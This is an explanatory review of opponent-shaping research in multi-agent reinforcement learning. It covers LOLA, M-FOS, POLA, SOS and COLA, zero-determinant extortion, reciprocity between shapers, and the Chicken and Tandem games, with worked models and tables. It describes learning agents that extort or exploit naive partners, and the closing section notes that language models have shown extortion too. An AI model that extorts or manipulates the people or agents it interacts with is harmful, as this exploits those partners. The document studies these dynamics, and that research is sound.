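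The model also contains the other type of strategy that Press and Dyson found. If r is exactly one half, the co-player's payoff is −2 + 2q whatever the co-player does, so the shaper sets that payoff by choosing q. A naive learner facing this policy has zero gradient and learns nothing.

Extortionate strategies can also take the extortioner's own last move into account. Meulemans and colleagues give the general formulas, which for this game become:

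| Previous round (own move first) | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| CC | 1 − φ(χ − 1) |
| CD | 1 − φ(2χ + 1) |
| DC | φ(χ + 2) |
| DD | 0 |

The number φ sets how strongly the strategy reacts and can be at most 1/(2χ + 1). At that maximum, the probability of cooperating is the same after CC and DC and is zero after CD, so the table describes the shaper in the small model. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection. For any χ above 1, it also sometimes defects after mutual cooperation, which is how it gets the larger share.

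Shapers find policies of this kind without being given the formulas. Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents against naive learners from 64 random starts, then found the values of χ and φ that best fitted each final policy. The extortion formulas fitted the learned policies well but did not fit 64 randomly chosen policies. The researchers did not expect an exact match, because Press and Dyson's theory concerns an infinite game without discounting, whereas these agents discounted later rounds slightly. The agents also maximised their total return over the naive learner's whole course of learning, including the period before it cooperates.

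Extortion can also succeed against people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments that paired human subjects with computer players using either extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate strategies earned more when the games were long enough and the subjects knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate players ended with an average above the payoff for mutual cooperation. Once people had learned how their partner behaved, they cooperated about as often with extortioners as with generous players.

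### What longer foresight adds

A shaper that considers many of the learner's updates can take into account that the learner will eventually finish learning. Any p above one half eventually brings a naive learner to full cooperation. After that, each reduction in p raises the shaper's payoff by the same amount. If lowering p to just above one half had no other effect, the shaper would earn almost -0.5 and the learner barely more than -2.

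The shaper has to choose between getting a large share of the gains and getting them quickly. With q at zero, the learner's gradient is 2p − 1, which approaches zero as p approaches one half, so the learner changes more slowly. If the learner moves by one tenth of its gradient after each game, going from never cooperating to always cooperating takes 10 updates when p is 1, 20 when p is 0.75, and 100 when p is 0.55.

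The shaper's best choice of p depends on the number of games. The next table shows approximately the best p for three horizons in the small model, with a learner that starts at y = 0.5 and a shaper that must keep the same p throughout.

| Games | Best p | Shaper's average payoff | Learner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | -1.08 | -1.54 |
| 100 | 0.60 | -0.69 | -1.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | -0.56 | -1.94 |

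With only 10 games, the shaper spends most of its time teaching, and even the best policy earns it less than mutual cooperation would. With 100 games, the length Lu and colleagues used, slower teaching reduces the shaper's total payoff relatively little, so it can extort more. A shaper that can change p between games can earn even more by playing tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates and then lowering p. M-FOS did something similar in the run that Lu and colleagues illustrate.

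Meulemans and colleagues tested how foresight affects LOLA by varying the number of naive steps that each agent simulated. They used LOLA-DiCE, an improved version that also includes the prediction term. They fixed a policy that LOLA-DiCE had learned with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new, randomly initialised naive learner against it. The policy extorted this learner into unequal cooperation. A longer look-ahead can therefore turn LOLA's mild advantage into extortion without the separate long game that M-FOS plays over policies.

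Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against a partner with no learning delay, so slow learning could not explain the partner's smaller share. This partner saw the policy that M-FOS would use in the next game and calculated its best response with a thousand steps of gradient ascent. It still cooperated on unequal terms, because cooperating was its best reply. M-FOS earned an average of -0.71. The payoffs that the partner could obtain against M-FOS's policy lay almost on a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would under zero-determinant extortion. As far as Lu and colleagues knew, M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover this kind of extortion.

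According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, M-FOS answered defection with defection, but answered cooperation with cooperation only most of the time. If the partner cooperated in every round, the payoff formulas imply that M-FOS cooperated in about 71 per cent of rounds. The partner would then have earned about -1.58, and the extortion factor would be roughly 3.

In the model, M-FOS could earn nearly -0.5 against a partner that responds perfectly and at once, so it extorted less than it could have. Discounting explains a small part of the difference, since with γ at 0.96 cooperation is worthwhile only with a contingency of at least about 0.52. A thousand gradient steps may also be too few to learn cooperation when the incentive is very weak, which would give M-FOS a reason to keep its offer well above the minimum.

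### Exploiting a slow learner

Extortion alone can't push a well-adapted partner below -2, because the partner could always defect instead. M-FOS left the gradient learner with -2.14 by alternating extortion with outright defection. The learner took only one gradient step per game, so it was always adapting to behavior that M-FOS had already changed.

A simple version of this cycle works in the small model. The shaper alternates between one game of constant defection and one game of tit-for-tat, and the learner again moves by one tenth of its gradient after each game.

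1. The learner starts a game with y at 1 and the shaper defects throughout. The shaper earns 0 and the learner earns -3. The learner's gradient is −1, so y falls to 0.9.
2. In the next game the shaper plays tit-for-tat. Both players cooperate in 90 per cent of rounds and earn -1.1. The learner's gradient is now +1, so y returns to 1 and the cycle starts again.

On average the shaper earns -0.55 and the learner -2.05. The shaper cooperates in 45 per cent of rounds and the learner in 95 per cent. With M-FOS, the shaper earned -0.51 and the learner -2.14, and they cooperated in about 40 and 95 per cent of rounds. Such a simple cycle can't reproduce everything that M-FOS did, but it shows that a small delay is enough to produce similar scores.

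The learner loses because it cooperates most just when the shaper stops rewarding it. This is true of any repeating cycle in the model in which q stays at zero and y stays between its limits. Write g for the learner's gradient in a given game and α for its learning rate. The next value of y is y + α·g, and its square is

y² + 2α·y·g + α²·g².

Over a complete cycle y returns to its starting value, so the changes in y² must add up to zero. The average of y·g is therefore −(α/2) times the average of g². With q at zero, the learner's payoff in each game is −2 + g·y, which gives

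learner's average payoff = −2 − (α/2) · (average of g²).

No ordering of rewards and punishments can raise this above -2. The loss grows with the size of the swings in the learner's incentives. For swings of a given size, it also grows with the learning rate, because a naive learner moves by a fixed step in response to the last game, and a higher rate makes it overshoot by more. The best-responding partner in the experiment by Lu and colleagues was protected because it saw the next policy before playing.

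A shaper with long foresight doesn't always use this method. The M-FOS agent that Lu and colleagues trained with a genetic algorithm gained about four times as much over mutual defection as its naive partner did, but the partner still did better than it would have under constant defection.

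## Why do two shapers end in reciprocity instead of mutual extortion?

A policy that extorts a naive learner does badly against a copy of itself. Suppose two players use the shaper's policy from the small model, cooperating with probability p = 0.75 after the other cooperates and q = 0 after the other defects. The chance that each cooperates then shrinks by a quarter every round. Even if both open with cooperation, each cooperates with a probability of only 0.24 five rounds later. With γ at 0.96, they average -1.86. Once both have defected, they can't restart cooperation, because neither ever cooperates after the other defects.

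Any two extortionate strategies both earn -2 against each other in the long run. Let u1 and u2 be the players' gains over -2. If player 1 enforces u1 = χ1·u2 and player 2 enforces u2 = χ2·u1, then u1 = χ1·χ2·u1. If either factor χ is above 1, this equation holds only when both gains are zero. The same happens when an extortioner plays against tit-for-tat, which has a factor of 1.

Shapers that extort naive learners earn more from each other than the -2 or so that mutual extortion would give them. Pairs of LOLA agents earned -1.04 each, and pairs of M-FOS agents earned -1.01 each. The deadlock applies only to fixed policies, and shapers keep learning. An extortioner's policy also gives any learner it plays against, including another extortioner, a reason to cooperate more.

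### Two players who both respond

The small model needs one change to cover this case. Both players now respond to each other's last move, with probabilities p1 and q1 for player 1 and p2 and q2 for player 2. Their contingencies are r1 = p1 − q1 and r2 = p2 − q2. In the long run each player's cooperation rate depends on the other's:

s1 = q1 + r1·s2 and s2 = q2 + r2·s1.

Solving the two equations gives

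s1 = (q1 + r1·q2) / (1 − r1·r2),

and the same formula with the labels exchanged for s2. Player 1's payoff is −2 + 2·s2 − s1, which becomes

V1 = −2 + 2·q2 + (2·r2 − 1)·s1.

The own-payoff term for player 1, which is the whole of a naive learner's update, then has two parts:

- for p1: (2·r2 − 1)·s2 / (1 − r1·r2)
- for q1: (2·r2 − 1)·(1 − s2) / (1 − r1·r2)

As before, the immediate net effect of one more cooperative move is 2·r2 − 1. Player 2's response then raises player 1's probability of cooperating two rounds after that move by r1·r2, and the exchange repeats. Summing these repeated effects divides the net effect by 1 − r1·r2. The factors s2 and 1 − s2 appear because player 1 uses p1 only after player 2 cooperated and q1 only after player 2 defected.

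The other factors can't be negative, so the sign depends only on the co-player's contingency, r2. Player 1 gains by cooperating more after either move if r2 is above one half, and by cooperating less if it is below.

Suppose both players have p at 0.80 and q at 0.05, giving each a contingency of 0.75. Each cooperates in 20 per cent of rounds and earns -1.8. The next table compares player 1's own-payoff term in this pair with its term against a partner that also cooperates in 20 per cent of rounds, but regardless of what player 1 does.

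| Partner | Partner's contingency | Partner's cooperation rate | Own-payoff term for p1 | Own-payoff term for q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.75 | 20% | +0.23 | +0.91 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 20% | -0.20 | -0.80 |

Player 1 has the same policy, update rule and payoff of -1.8 in both rows. The only difference is how much the partner's behavior depends on what player 1 does, and this reverses the direction in which player 1 learns. A shaper has no reason to be generous within a game to a naive learner that cooperates at a fixed rate, but it does have a reason when its partner is another shaper that reciprocates strongly enough.

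LaPorte and Nowak (2023), in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, give the same rule for a population in which everyone plays nearly the same policy of this kind. Both probabilities rise if r is greater than the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit, which is one half in the game used here, and both fall if r is smaller. They also note that following the payoff gradient never moves r across this threshold in either direction.

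### Why naive learners don't become reciprocal

A naive learner has no term that rewards it for making its cooperation conditional. In the formula for V1, player 1's policy matters only through s1, its own rate of cooperation. Against the conditional partner in the table, player 1 would earn -1.8 whether it copied that partner's policy or cooperated at random 20 per cent of the time, so a naive learner has no reason to favour either policy.

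Player 2 would come to cooperate more if player 1 copied its moves, and less if player 1 cooperated at random. The naive gradient leaves out this difference because it holds player 2's policy fixed.

The naive gradient always moves p and q in the same direction, but usually at different speeds, so it can still change a player's contingency as a side effect. Becoming a reciprocator means raising p while lowering q, and in this model only the shaping term pushes a player that way.

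### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues tested what happens when two extortioners keep learning. They trained agents against naive learners until the agents learned to extort them, then trained two of these agents against each other. Both agents became cooperative, which the paper attributes to each agent's extortion policy shaping the other towards more cooperation.

In this second stage, according to the paper's appendix, Meulemans and colleagues trained each shaper against another shaper using only the own-payoff term, which is the partial gradient of its own return with the other agent held fixed. Neither agent therefore calculated its effect on the other's learning while they moved from extortion to cooperation. Both had already learned to make their actions depend on the other agent's by shaping naive learners, and each one's conditional behavior was enough to change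 the direction of the other's ordinary gradient.

Weis and colleagues found the same change in their agents, which read the whole history of a game. They trained agents to extort a partner that adapts during a game, then trained two of these extortioners together. Over ten random seeds, the agents became more cooperative both across training and within single games. Two fixed memory-one extortioners can't become more cooperative within a game, because their responses stay the same throughout.

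The small model shows how such a transition can happen. At the deadlock, both players have q at zero and neither cooperates, so the own-payoff term for p is zero. For q it is (2·r2 − 1)/(1 − r1·r2), which is about +1.14 if both players have p at 0.75. The players can therefore leave the deadlock by raising q, which means forgiving some defections. An extortioner needs a contingency above one half to teach a naive learner to cooperate, and that same contingency makes forgiveness profitable for another extortioner playing against it.

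If the players are identical and learn in small steps, their updates to p and q are in the ratio s to 1 − s, which equals the ratio of q to 1 − p. This keeps (1 − p)² + q² constant while they learn, so a pair that starts with p at 0.75 and q at 0 ends with p at 1 and q at 0.25. This policy, a form of generous tit-for-tat, always returns cooperation and forgives one defection in four. Both players then earn -1.

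Very harsh extortioners don't reach full cooperation. If p starts below about 0.65, which corresponds to an extortion factor above about 4.6, the players' contingencies fall to one half first. Their own-payoff terms are then zero, so learning stops. When p starts at 0.60, they stop at a cooperation rate of 24 per cent and earn -1.76 each.

One extortioner may start out harsher than the other. Suppose player 1 has p at 0.9, player 2 has p at 0.7, and both have q at zero. The own-payoff term for q is +1.08 for player 1 and +2.16 for player 2, so player 2, the harsher one, starts to concede twice as fast. Cooperating is more profitable for player 2 because its partner returns cooperation more reliably. As long as both contingencies stay above one half, each player gains by cooperating more until both cooperate all the time, so they can't settle at an unequal split.

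Reciprocity depends on both players learning. If player 2 kept its policy fixed while player 1 learned, player 1 would end up always cooperating on player 2's terms, as a naive learner does.

### Two LOLA agents

LOLA agents can learn reciprocity against each other without first practising on naive learners. Their update already contains the shaping term, which raises each agent's contingency from the start. For two identical players in the model, the shaping terms are

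- for p: η(2 − r)·[(2 − r)(s² + (1 − s)²) + (2r − 1)(2s − 1)s] / (1 − r²)³
- for q: −η(2 − r)·[(2 − r)(s² + (1 − s)²) − (2r − 1)(2s − 1)(1 − s)] / (1 − r²)³

Neither expression in square brackets can be negative, so the shaping term raises p and lowers q here too. The next table shows two LOLA agents that start with p and q at 0.5. The look-ahead rate η is 0.4 and each probability moves by one tenth of its update, as in the earlier example with a naive learner.

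| Step | p | q | r | Cooperation rate | Own-payoff term for p | Shaping term for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | -0.50 | +0.80 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 44% | -0.31 | +0.77 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 38% | -0.16 | +0.85 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 31% | -0.01 | +1.19 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 14% | +0.13 | +4.46 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | depends on the opening move | | |

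At first the agents cooperate less, because they learn to punish defection faster than they learn to return cooperation. Once their contingencies pass one half, the own-payoff term for p becomes positive. Both terms then increase p, and after five steps the agents have reached tit-for-tat.

Against a naive learner with the same η, the own-payoff term brought p back down to 0.75. The same update rule therefore leads to full reciprocity with another shaper and to extortion of a naive learner. The outcomes differ because the other shaper's contingency rises, while the naive learner's stays at zero.

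For q, the two terms start to conflict at about the same point, with the own-payoff term favouring forgiving defections and the shaping term favouring punishing them. In this example the shaping term outweighs the own-payoff term, so the agents learn to punish defections. This fits the mostly tit-for-tat play that Foerster and colleagues found between LOLA agents.

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout only if both open with cooperation, but the model doesn't include the opening move. In a discounted game, the own-payoff term favours opening with cooperation against a partner whose moves depend strongly enough on the agent's own. The model is undiscounted, so it can't show whether LOLA agents will learn to do this. The evidence that they usually do is their scores in the experiments.

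### What happens with a longer look-ahead

Meulemans and colleagues attribute LOLA's cooperation to how its simulation starts. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts with the other agent's actual parameters. If the other agent is also a shaper, the simulated learner starts out as a reciprocator or an extortioner, and after one small step it still behaves much like the actual agent. The LOLA agent's update therefore includes both the benefit of shaping a learner and the benefit of cooperating with a partner that responds strongly.

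A longer simulation should weaken the second effect. LOLA-DiCE calculates the agent's return after all the simulated steps, by which time the simulated learner has adapted to the agent and may have lost the contingency that the real peer has.

The small model shows how this can happen. Both players again have p = 0.80 and q = 0.05. Player 1 keeps its policy fixed and simulates a naive learner that starts as a copy of player 2 and moves by one tenth of its gradient at each step. The last two columns show player 1's own-payoff term, calculated against the simulated learner's policy.

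| Simulated steps | Simulated learner's contingency | Own-payoff term for p | Own-payoff term for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | +0.23 | +0.91 |
| 1 | 0.68 | +0.27 | +0.48 |
| 3 | 0.63 | +0.27 | +0.21 |
| 10 | 0.48 | -0.04 | -0.01 |
| 20 | 0.28 | -0.51 | -0.04 |

The simulated learner learns that cooperating raises its payoff, and gradually starts to cooperate whatever player 1 does. After ten steps its contingency has fallen below one half, and the own-payoff term changes sign and pushes player 1 away from cooperation. Player 1 is now adapting to a simulated partner that would tolerate extortion, although its real partner would not. The step at which the sign changes depends on the step size chosen for this example.

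Meulemans and colleagues trained two separate LOLA-DiCE agents against each other with 1, 2, 3, 10 or 20 look-ahead steps. The agents used memory-one policies and exact gradients, with γ = 0.95, and the researchers averaged the results over 64 random seeds. Agents with few look-ahead steps learned to cooperate. As the number of steps grew, the agents' rewards fell towards those of mutual defection.

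The agents had learned to extort, and two extortioners earn little from each other. Unconditional defection could also explain the low rewards, but the 20-step policy was the one that extorted a new naive learner, which constant defection can't do.

Meulemans and colleagues then tried to restore the own-payoff term that the long simulation had removed. According to the appendix, they took a weighted average of the LOLA-DiCE gradient and the own-payoff term, which is the partial gradient of the agent's own return, calculated against the peer's actual policy. The main text is less clear. Its formula appears to differentiate the agent's return with respect to the other agent's parameters, which would not give a direction for changing the agent's own policy.

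| Look-ahead steps | Weight on the LOLA-DiCE gradient | Weight on the own-payoff term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

This change improved the rewards of agents with many look-ahead steps. The own-payoff term is unlikely to have done this alone, since naive learners use only that term and usually end up defecting. The result supports the view that shapers need both the own-payoff term and opponent shaping to cooperate. It is less clear how much of each they need, because the weights differed between conditions and every increase in the own-payoff term also reduced the weight on LOLA-DiCE.

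### Limits of the explanation

The experiments show that extortioners can become cooperative by training together, and that long look-aheads disrupt cooperation between LOLA-DiCE agents. The model explains both results by contingency. The original LOLA agents of 2017 may have cooperated for the same reason. This is an interpretation, but a plausible one, because their algorithm calculates its own-payoff term against the peer's current policy and looks only one step ahead.

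The simple rule about the sign of the gradient also depends on players responding only to each other's last move. A full memory-one policy can also respond to the player's own last move, and its gradient is more complicated. In the game LaPorte and colleagues studied, the gradient lowered all four cooperation probabilities at about half of the 6,561 starting policies and raised all four at only 1,424. At most of the others it raised some and lowered the rest, so no single threshold describes the whole space.

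LOLA's result also depends on how the programmer represents a policy as numbers. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, using memory-one policies in prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. They counted a pair as having found tit-for-tat if it earned more than 80 per cent of the best joint reward and each agent cooperated with a probability below 0.65 after the other defected. When each situation had its own parameter and the settings were well chosen, LOLA agents met both criteria in all 20 runs.

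Zhao and colleagues then mixed the parameters using a reversible linear transformation. The agents could still represent the same policies, but LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat in any run. They also gave two neural networks different weights that produced the same behaviour, and after a single LOLA update the networks had very different policies. The payoffs and the players' contingencies were the same in the two cases, so these alone don't determine whether two shapers will reach reciprocity.

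## When do shapers fail to cooperate with each other?

Two shapers can defect because neither learns that rewarding cooperation changes its partner's behavior. They can also learn to influence each other and still do badly in games where an agent gains influence by refusing to give way. Training partners, the look-ahead rate and the policy representation affect whether shapers learn reciprocity. The game's payoffs determine whether an agent must reciprocate to influence its partner.

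### Training partners

Meulemans and colleagues trained shapers in two kinds of pool, over 32 random seeds. The shapers learned to cooperate with each other when the pool also contained naive learners, but stayed in mutual defection when it contained only shapers. The researchers think this happens because shapers that meet only each other never observe a partner learning, so their gradients contain no information about how constant defection or tit-for-tat would change a partner's later policy.

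In this experiment, that information was missing by design, because shapers followed only the own-payoff term when they met each other. Removing the naive learners removed the shaping term, so the remaining agents learned exactly as naive learners do. Two LOLA agents usually cooperate without naive partners, because each simulates a naive learner when computing its own update. The experiment therefore doesn't show that every kind of shaper needs naive partners.

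The neural-network agents trained with COALA-PG also failed to cooperate when their pool had no naive learners. Their output layers started at zero, so at first each agent cooperated half the time whatever its partner did, and the own-payoff term pushed both towards defection.

Constant defection is not an equilibrium if the population includes any naive learners, because an agent that rewards cooperation shapes the naive learners and does no worse against constant defectors than if it always defected.

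To test this, Meulemans and colleagues trained shapers in a mixed pool, starting them with a 1 per cent chance of cooperating in every situation. In eight runs, the shapers quickly learned to shape the naive learners, but took longer to cooperate fully with each other. Shaping naive learners gave them no reason to cooperate on the first move. They gained that incentive from playing other shapers, once those shapers had also begun to reward cooperation.

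Shapers can fail to cooperate even when the pool includes naive learners. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same networks with the M-FOS gradient rule, the whole mixed group ended up defecting. Each naive learner updated its policy from 16 parallel games, so a single move had only a small effect on what it learned. The M-FOS rule gave the payoff from the current game 16 times too much weight relative to later games, which outweighed the benefit of shaping.

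The original M-FOS agents did cooperate, using small tables of probabilities and exactly calculated returns. Lu and colleagues recognised that training M-FOS agents only against each other amounts to independent learning, whose result depends heavily on the starting point. They therefore began by pairing every M-FOS agent with naive learners, then lowered the probability of such pairings to zero, slowly enough for the agents to keep playing nearly optimally against the current mix of partners. By the end, the agents' policies against each other were close to tit-for-tat.

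This schedule resembles the experiment in which two trained extortioners became cooperative by playing each other, but shapers can also cooperate while naive learners remain in the pool. Meulemans and colleagues also started agents with a tit-for-tat policy in a pool that always contained both naive learners and shapers. The agents moved to policies that shaped naive learners faster, but still cooperated fully with each other.

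### The look-ahead rate and the representation of a policy

An agent with a shaping term can still defect if that term is too weak. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Willi and colleagues, every algorithm learned mutual defection at a look-ahead rate of 0.03, while LOLA learned tit-for-tat at a rate of 1. In the earlier example of two LOLA agents, lowering η from 0.4 to 0.03 would cut the initial shaping term for p from +0.80 to +0.06, too little to outweigh the own-payoff term of -0.50.

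How the policy is represented can matter just as much. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a transformation that made one parameter affect the agent's behavior in all five situations stopped LOLA from finding tit-for-tat. Raising that parameter by 1 added 1 to the log-odds of cooperating after the agent had cooperated and its partner had defected, and subtracted 2 from the log-odds in each of the other four situations.

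A gradient step then gives those four situations a large common push. If g is the gradient for one of them, G the sum of all four, and h the gradient for the situation with the special parameter, the log-odds change in proportion to

g + 4G − 2h.

Only the first term differs between the four situations, so the rest push the agent in the same direction in all of them. This makes tit-for-tat harder to learn, because it requires the agent to cooperate in three situations and defect in the fourth, after mutual defection.

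Zhao and colleagues also varied the benefit of cooperation through a factor f, and found that LOLA with neural networks failed to find tit-for-tat at the lower values of f, where agents have to reciprocate more strongly. Each act of cooperation subtracts 1 from the cooperator's payoff and adds f/2 to both players' payoffs. The game is a social dilemma when f lies between 1 and 2, and f = 4/3 gives the prisoner's dilemma used here, apart from a change of scale. Cooperating raises a player's overall payoff only if the partner's contingency exceeds (2 − f)/f, which is 0.5 at f = 4/3 and about 0.82 at f = 1.1.

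Their remedy, proximal LOLA or POLA, changes how the algorithm measures the size of a step. An ordinary gradient step is the best answer to a problem with two parts: increase a straight-line estimate of the return, but pay a penalty for the squared distance between the old and new parameters. That distance is a poor measure of behaviour, since a small change in one network's weights can alter its play more than a large change in another's. POLA instead penalises the difference between the old and new probabilities of each action. The shaper chooses new parameters θ1′ to maximise

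V1(θ1′, θ2′) − β · D(old policy, new policy),

where D measures the difference in behaviour and β sets the strength of the penalty. θ2′ is the co-player's predicted response to θ1′, which the agent calculates with the same kind of penalty.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if two pairs of agents behave the same way, they still do after an ideal POLA update, provided the update has a unique solution. Finding that solution exactly is usually impractical, so the versions they implement approximate it with repeated gradient steps. The version for memory-one policies found tit-for-tat with both tables and neural networks, and it kept most of its performance with the transformed parameters.

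In a further experiment, ten pairs of recurrent networks learned the prisoner's dilemma with LOLA and ten with POLA, all with access to the whole history of the game. The LOLA agents often learned to always defect. The POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other, but defected with high probability against a fixed program that always defected, so their cooperation was conditional. In the Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative score of one third of a point per time step. They scored slightly lower when they had to estimate each other's policies from observed moves. POLA's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, because each update usually requires many simulated games.

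### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In the version used by Lu and colleagues, each player gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets -1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and get -100 each. There are two equilibria in which one player always swerves and the other always goes straight, and each player prefers the one in which the other swerves.

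| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoff to 1 | Payoff to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive | naive | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | naive | 0.94 | -0.97 |
| LOLA | LOLA | -85.96 | -85.96 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | -0.01 | -0.01 |
| M-FOS (random first policy) | LOLA | -0.94 | 0.87 |
| M-FOS (learned first policy) | LOLA | 0.50 | -1.50 |

The two payoffs add up to zero unless the players crash, so a pair's average payoff is -100 times its crash rate. The LOLA agents therefore crashed about 86 per cent of the time. According to Lu and colleagues, LOLA goes straight with high probability after one update against most random policies. This makes most learning partners swerve, but another LOLA agent also goes straight.

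LOLA's update rule shows why. Let x and y be the two players' probabilities of going straight in a single round. Player 1's payoff is

V1 = x − y − 100xy,

and player 2's is the same with x and y exchanged. Player 1's own-payoff term is 1 − 100y, so a naive learner swerves more often if its partner goes straight more than 1 per cent of the time. The shaping term is

100η(1 + 100x).

This is always positive. Going straight makes a naive learner swerve, which benefits the shaper. Against such a learner, y falls to 0, x rises to 1, and the shaper earns 1 while the learner earns -1.

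If both players are identical LOLA agents, each player's update is 1 − 100x + 100η(1 + 100x). At any look-ahead rate of 0.01 or more, this is positive for every value of x, so both players learn to go straight. As crashes become more likely, swerving becomes more attractive, but the shaping term also grows because getting the partner to swerve would be worth more. This calculation treats the probabilities themselves as parameters. If the parameters were log-odds instead, the terms would shrink as the probabilities approached 1, so the agents could stop short of crashing every time.

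In Chicken, the results between LOLA and M-FOS depended heavily on which agent committed first. M-FOS normally started from a random policy, and LOLA was already going straight after one update. M-FOS then mostly swerved and lost 0.94 per round. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS learn its first policy, it gained 0.50 and LOLA lost 1.50. Shapers don't always fail in Chicken, since two M-FOS agents avoided nearly all crashes.

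*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* also tested opponent shaping in Chicken, with players that could predict each other's moves. Shaping reliably led to mutual cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, an agent could use shaping to steer its partner towards its own preferred equilibrium, but two agents that both tried this could crash.

Willi and colleagues found that the result also depends on how LOLA is calculated. In Chicken with the same payoffs, LOLA agents crashed at high look-ahead rates when they used the straight-line approximation, but swerved when they calculated the exact return after the predicted step. Lu and colleagues write their LOLA update in the exact form, yet their agents crashed. The two teams used different step sizes, which may explain the disagreement, but neither paper resolves it.

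### Wrong beliefs and the Tandem game

Researchers suspected that LOLA's mistaken belief in a naive partner caused what they called its "arrogant" behaviour when two LOLA agents meet: each agent expects to shape its partner without having to adapt to the partner's shaping. The usual example is the Tandem game, in which player 1 chooses any number x, player 2 chooses any number y, and their payoffs are

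V1 = −(x + y)² + 2x and V2 = −(x + y)² + 2y.

Each player gains by raising its own number, x or y, but both lose if the sum S = x + y is far from zero. A naive learner's gradient is 2 − 2S, so two naive learners stop when S is 1. Their combined payoff, 2S − 2S², is then zero.

Two LOLA agents don't stop at S = 1, because the shaping term, 4ηS, is still positive there. Each agent raises its number because a naive partner would respond by lowering its own. This works against a naive learner, whose number keeps falling while LOLA's keeps rising and LOLA's payoff grows without limit. When both agents use LOLA, both numbers rise and both players lose.

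Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which Alistair Letcher and colleagues introduced in 2018, prevents this by multiplying the shaping term by a factor between 0 and 1. At every step, the algorithm chooses the largest factor for which the update does not point against the one the agent would make without shaping, and for which the update shrinks to zero wherever the naive gradient does. Two SOS agents therefore stop at S = 1, as naive learners do.

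In 100 simulated runs of the Tandem game, *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* found that two SOS agents earned more than two LOLA agents, but that LOLA exploited SOS. Choosing an algorithm for an agent in this game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, because each person does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses, yet both do better if they both choose SOS than if they both choose LOLA.

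SOS can also remove threats that would lead to a fairer result. In the same paper's ultimatum game, a proposer can split 10 dollars equally or keep 8. If the responder rejects the unequal split, both get nothing. Accepting 2 dollars is always better than rejecting it, so the responder's naive gradient points toward acceptance, and SOS never reverses that direction. A LOLA responder can learn to reject, which gives the proposer a reason to offer an equal split.

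Willi and colleagues tried to correct the mistaken belief. One approach is to assume that the partner is a LOLA agent, then that it is a LOLA agent that expects a LOLA agent, and so on. This doesn't always converge. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1 and S at zero, the naive step is 2, LOLA's is 6, and the steps at the next two levels are 14 and 30.

COLA (Consistent LOLA) is an alternative that trains two neural networks, each of which outputs one player's update. Training reduces the gap between each update and the update that would be right given the other player's. If both gaps are zero, each player correctly predicts how the other will learn.

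Correct predictions did not solve the problem. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent agents can still leave the points where naive learners would stop, and COLA did so in their experiments. They also derive exact consistent updates for the Tandem game. Of the two solutions of the simple form they consider, only one makes the players converge. The next table compares that solution with exact LOLA, using values calculated from the formulas in the two papers.

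| Look-ahead rate | Two LOLA agents: S | Combined payoff | Two consistent agents: S | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.31 | -0.82 | 1.17 | -0.40 |
| 0.25 | 3.00 | -12.00 | 1.37 | -1.00 |
| 0.4 | 21.00 | -840.00 | 1.52 | -1.60 |

Consistency greatly reduces the damage, especially at high look-ahead rates, but the agents still do worse than two naive learners, whose combined payoff is zero. This is because each agent, even though it accounts for its partner also being a shaper, can still lower the partner's next step slightly by raising its own number, and both are worse off when both do so. At a rate of 0.1, raising x by 1 lowers the partner's next step by 0.15, compared with 0.20 for a naive learner.

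COLA did help elsewhere. At high look-ahead rates, it was the only method tested that consistently reached the equal split in the ultimatum game. In the prisoner's dilemma, its policies were noisier than tit-for-tat but earned close to the best total payoff. COLA agents also swerved in Chicken, but consistency can't be the only explanation for that, because exact LOLA, which has inconsistent beliefs, and competitive gradient descent, which has no shaping term, swerved too.

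### When influence has to be mutual

In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper can make a naive learner cooperate only by responding to the learner's moves, and this also gives another shaper a reason to cooperate. But agents still have to account for how their actual partner responds, and LOLA-DiCE agents with long look-aheads failed to do this.

In Chicken and the Tandem game, an agent can influence its partner without letting the partner influence it. A driver who always goes straight doesn't respond to the other driver at all (a contingency of zero), but still makes a naive learner swerve. A player in the Tandem game can push its partner's number down by raising its own, without offering anything in return. The shaping term favours influence in all three games, but it leads to cooperation only when that influence has to be mutual.

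## Does the pattern appear without a hand-built shaping gradient, and in language models?

Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach agents both to extort adaptive partners and to cooperate with each other, even when their updates contain no term for a partner's learning. In the clearest experiment, cooperation depended on agents training with varied partners and not knowing which kind they faced. Language models have also shown both behaviours, but mostly in separate experiments with different training methods.

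### Adapting within a game

Weis and colleagues trained their history-reading agents in a mixed pool, where each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one policy. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer its behaviour from its moves.

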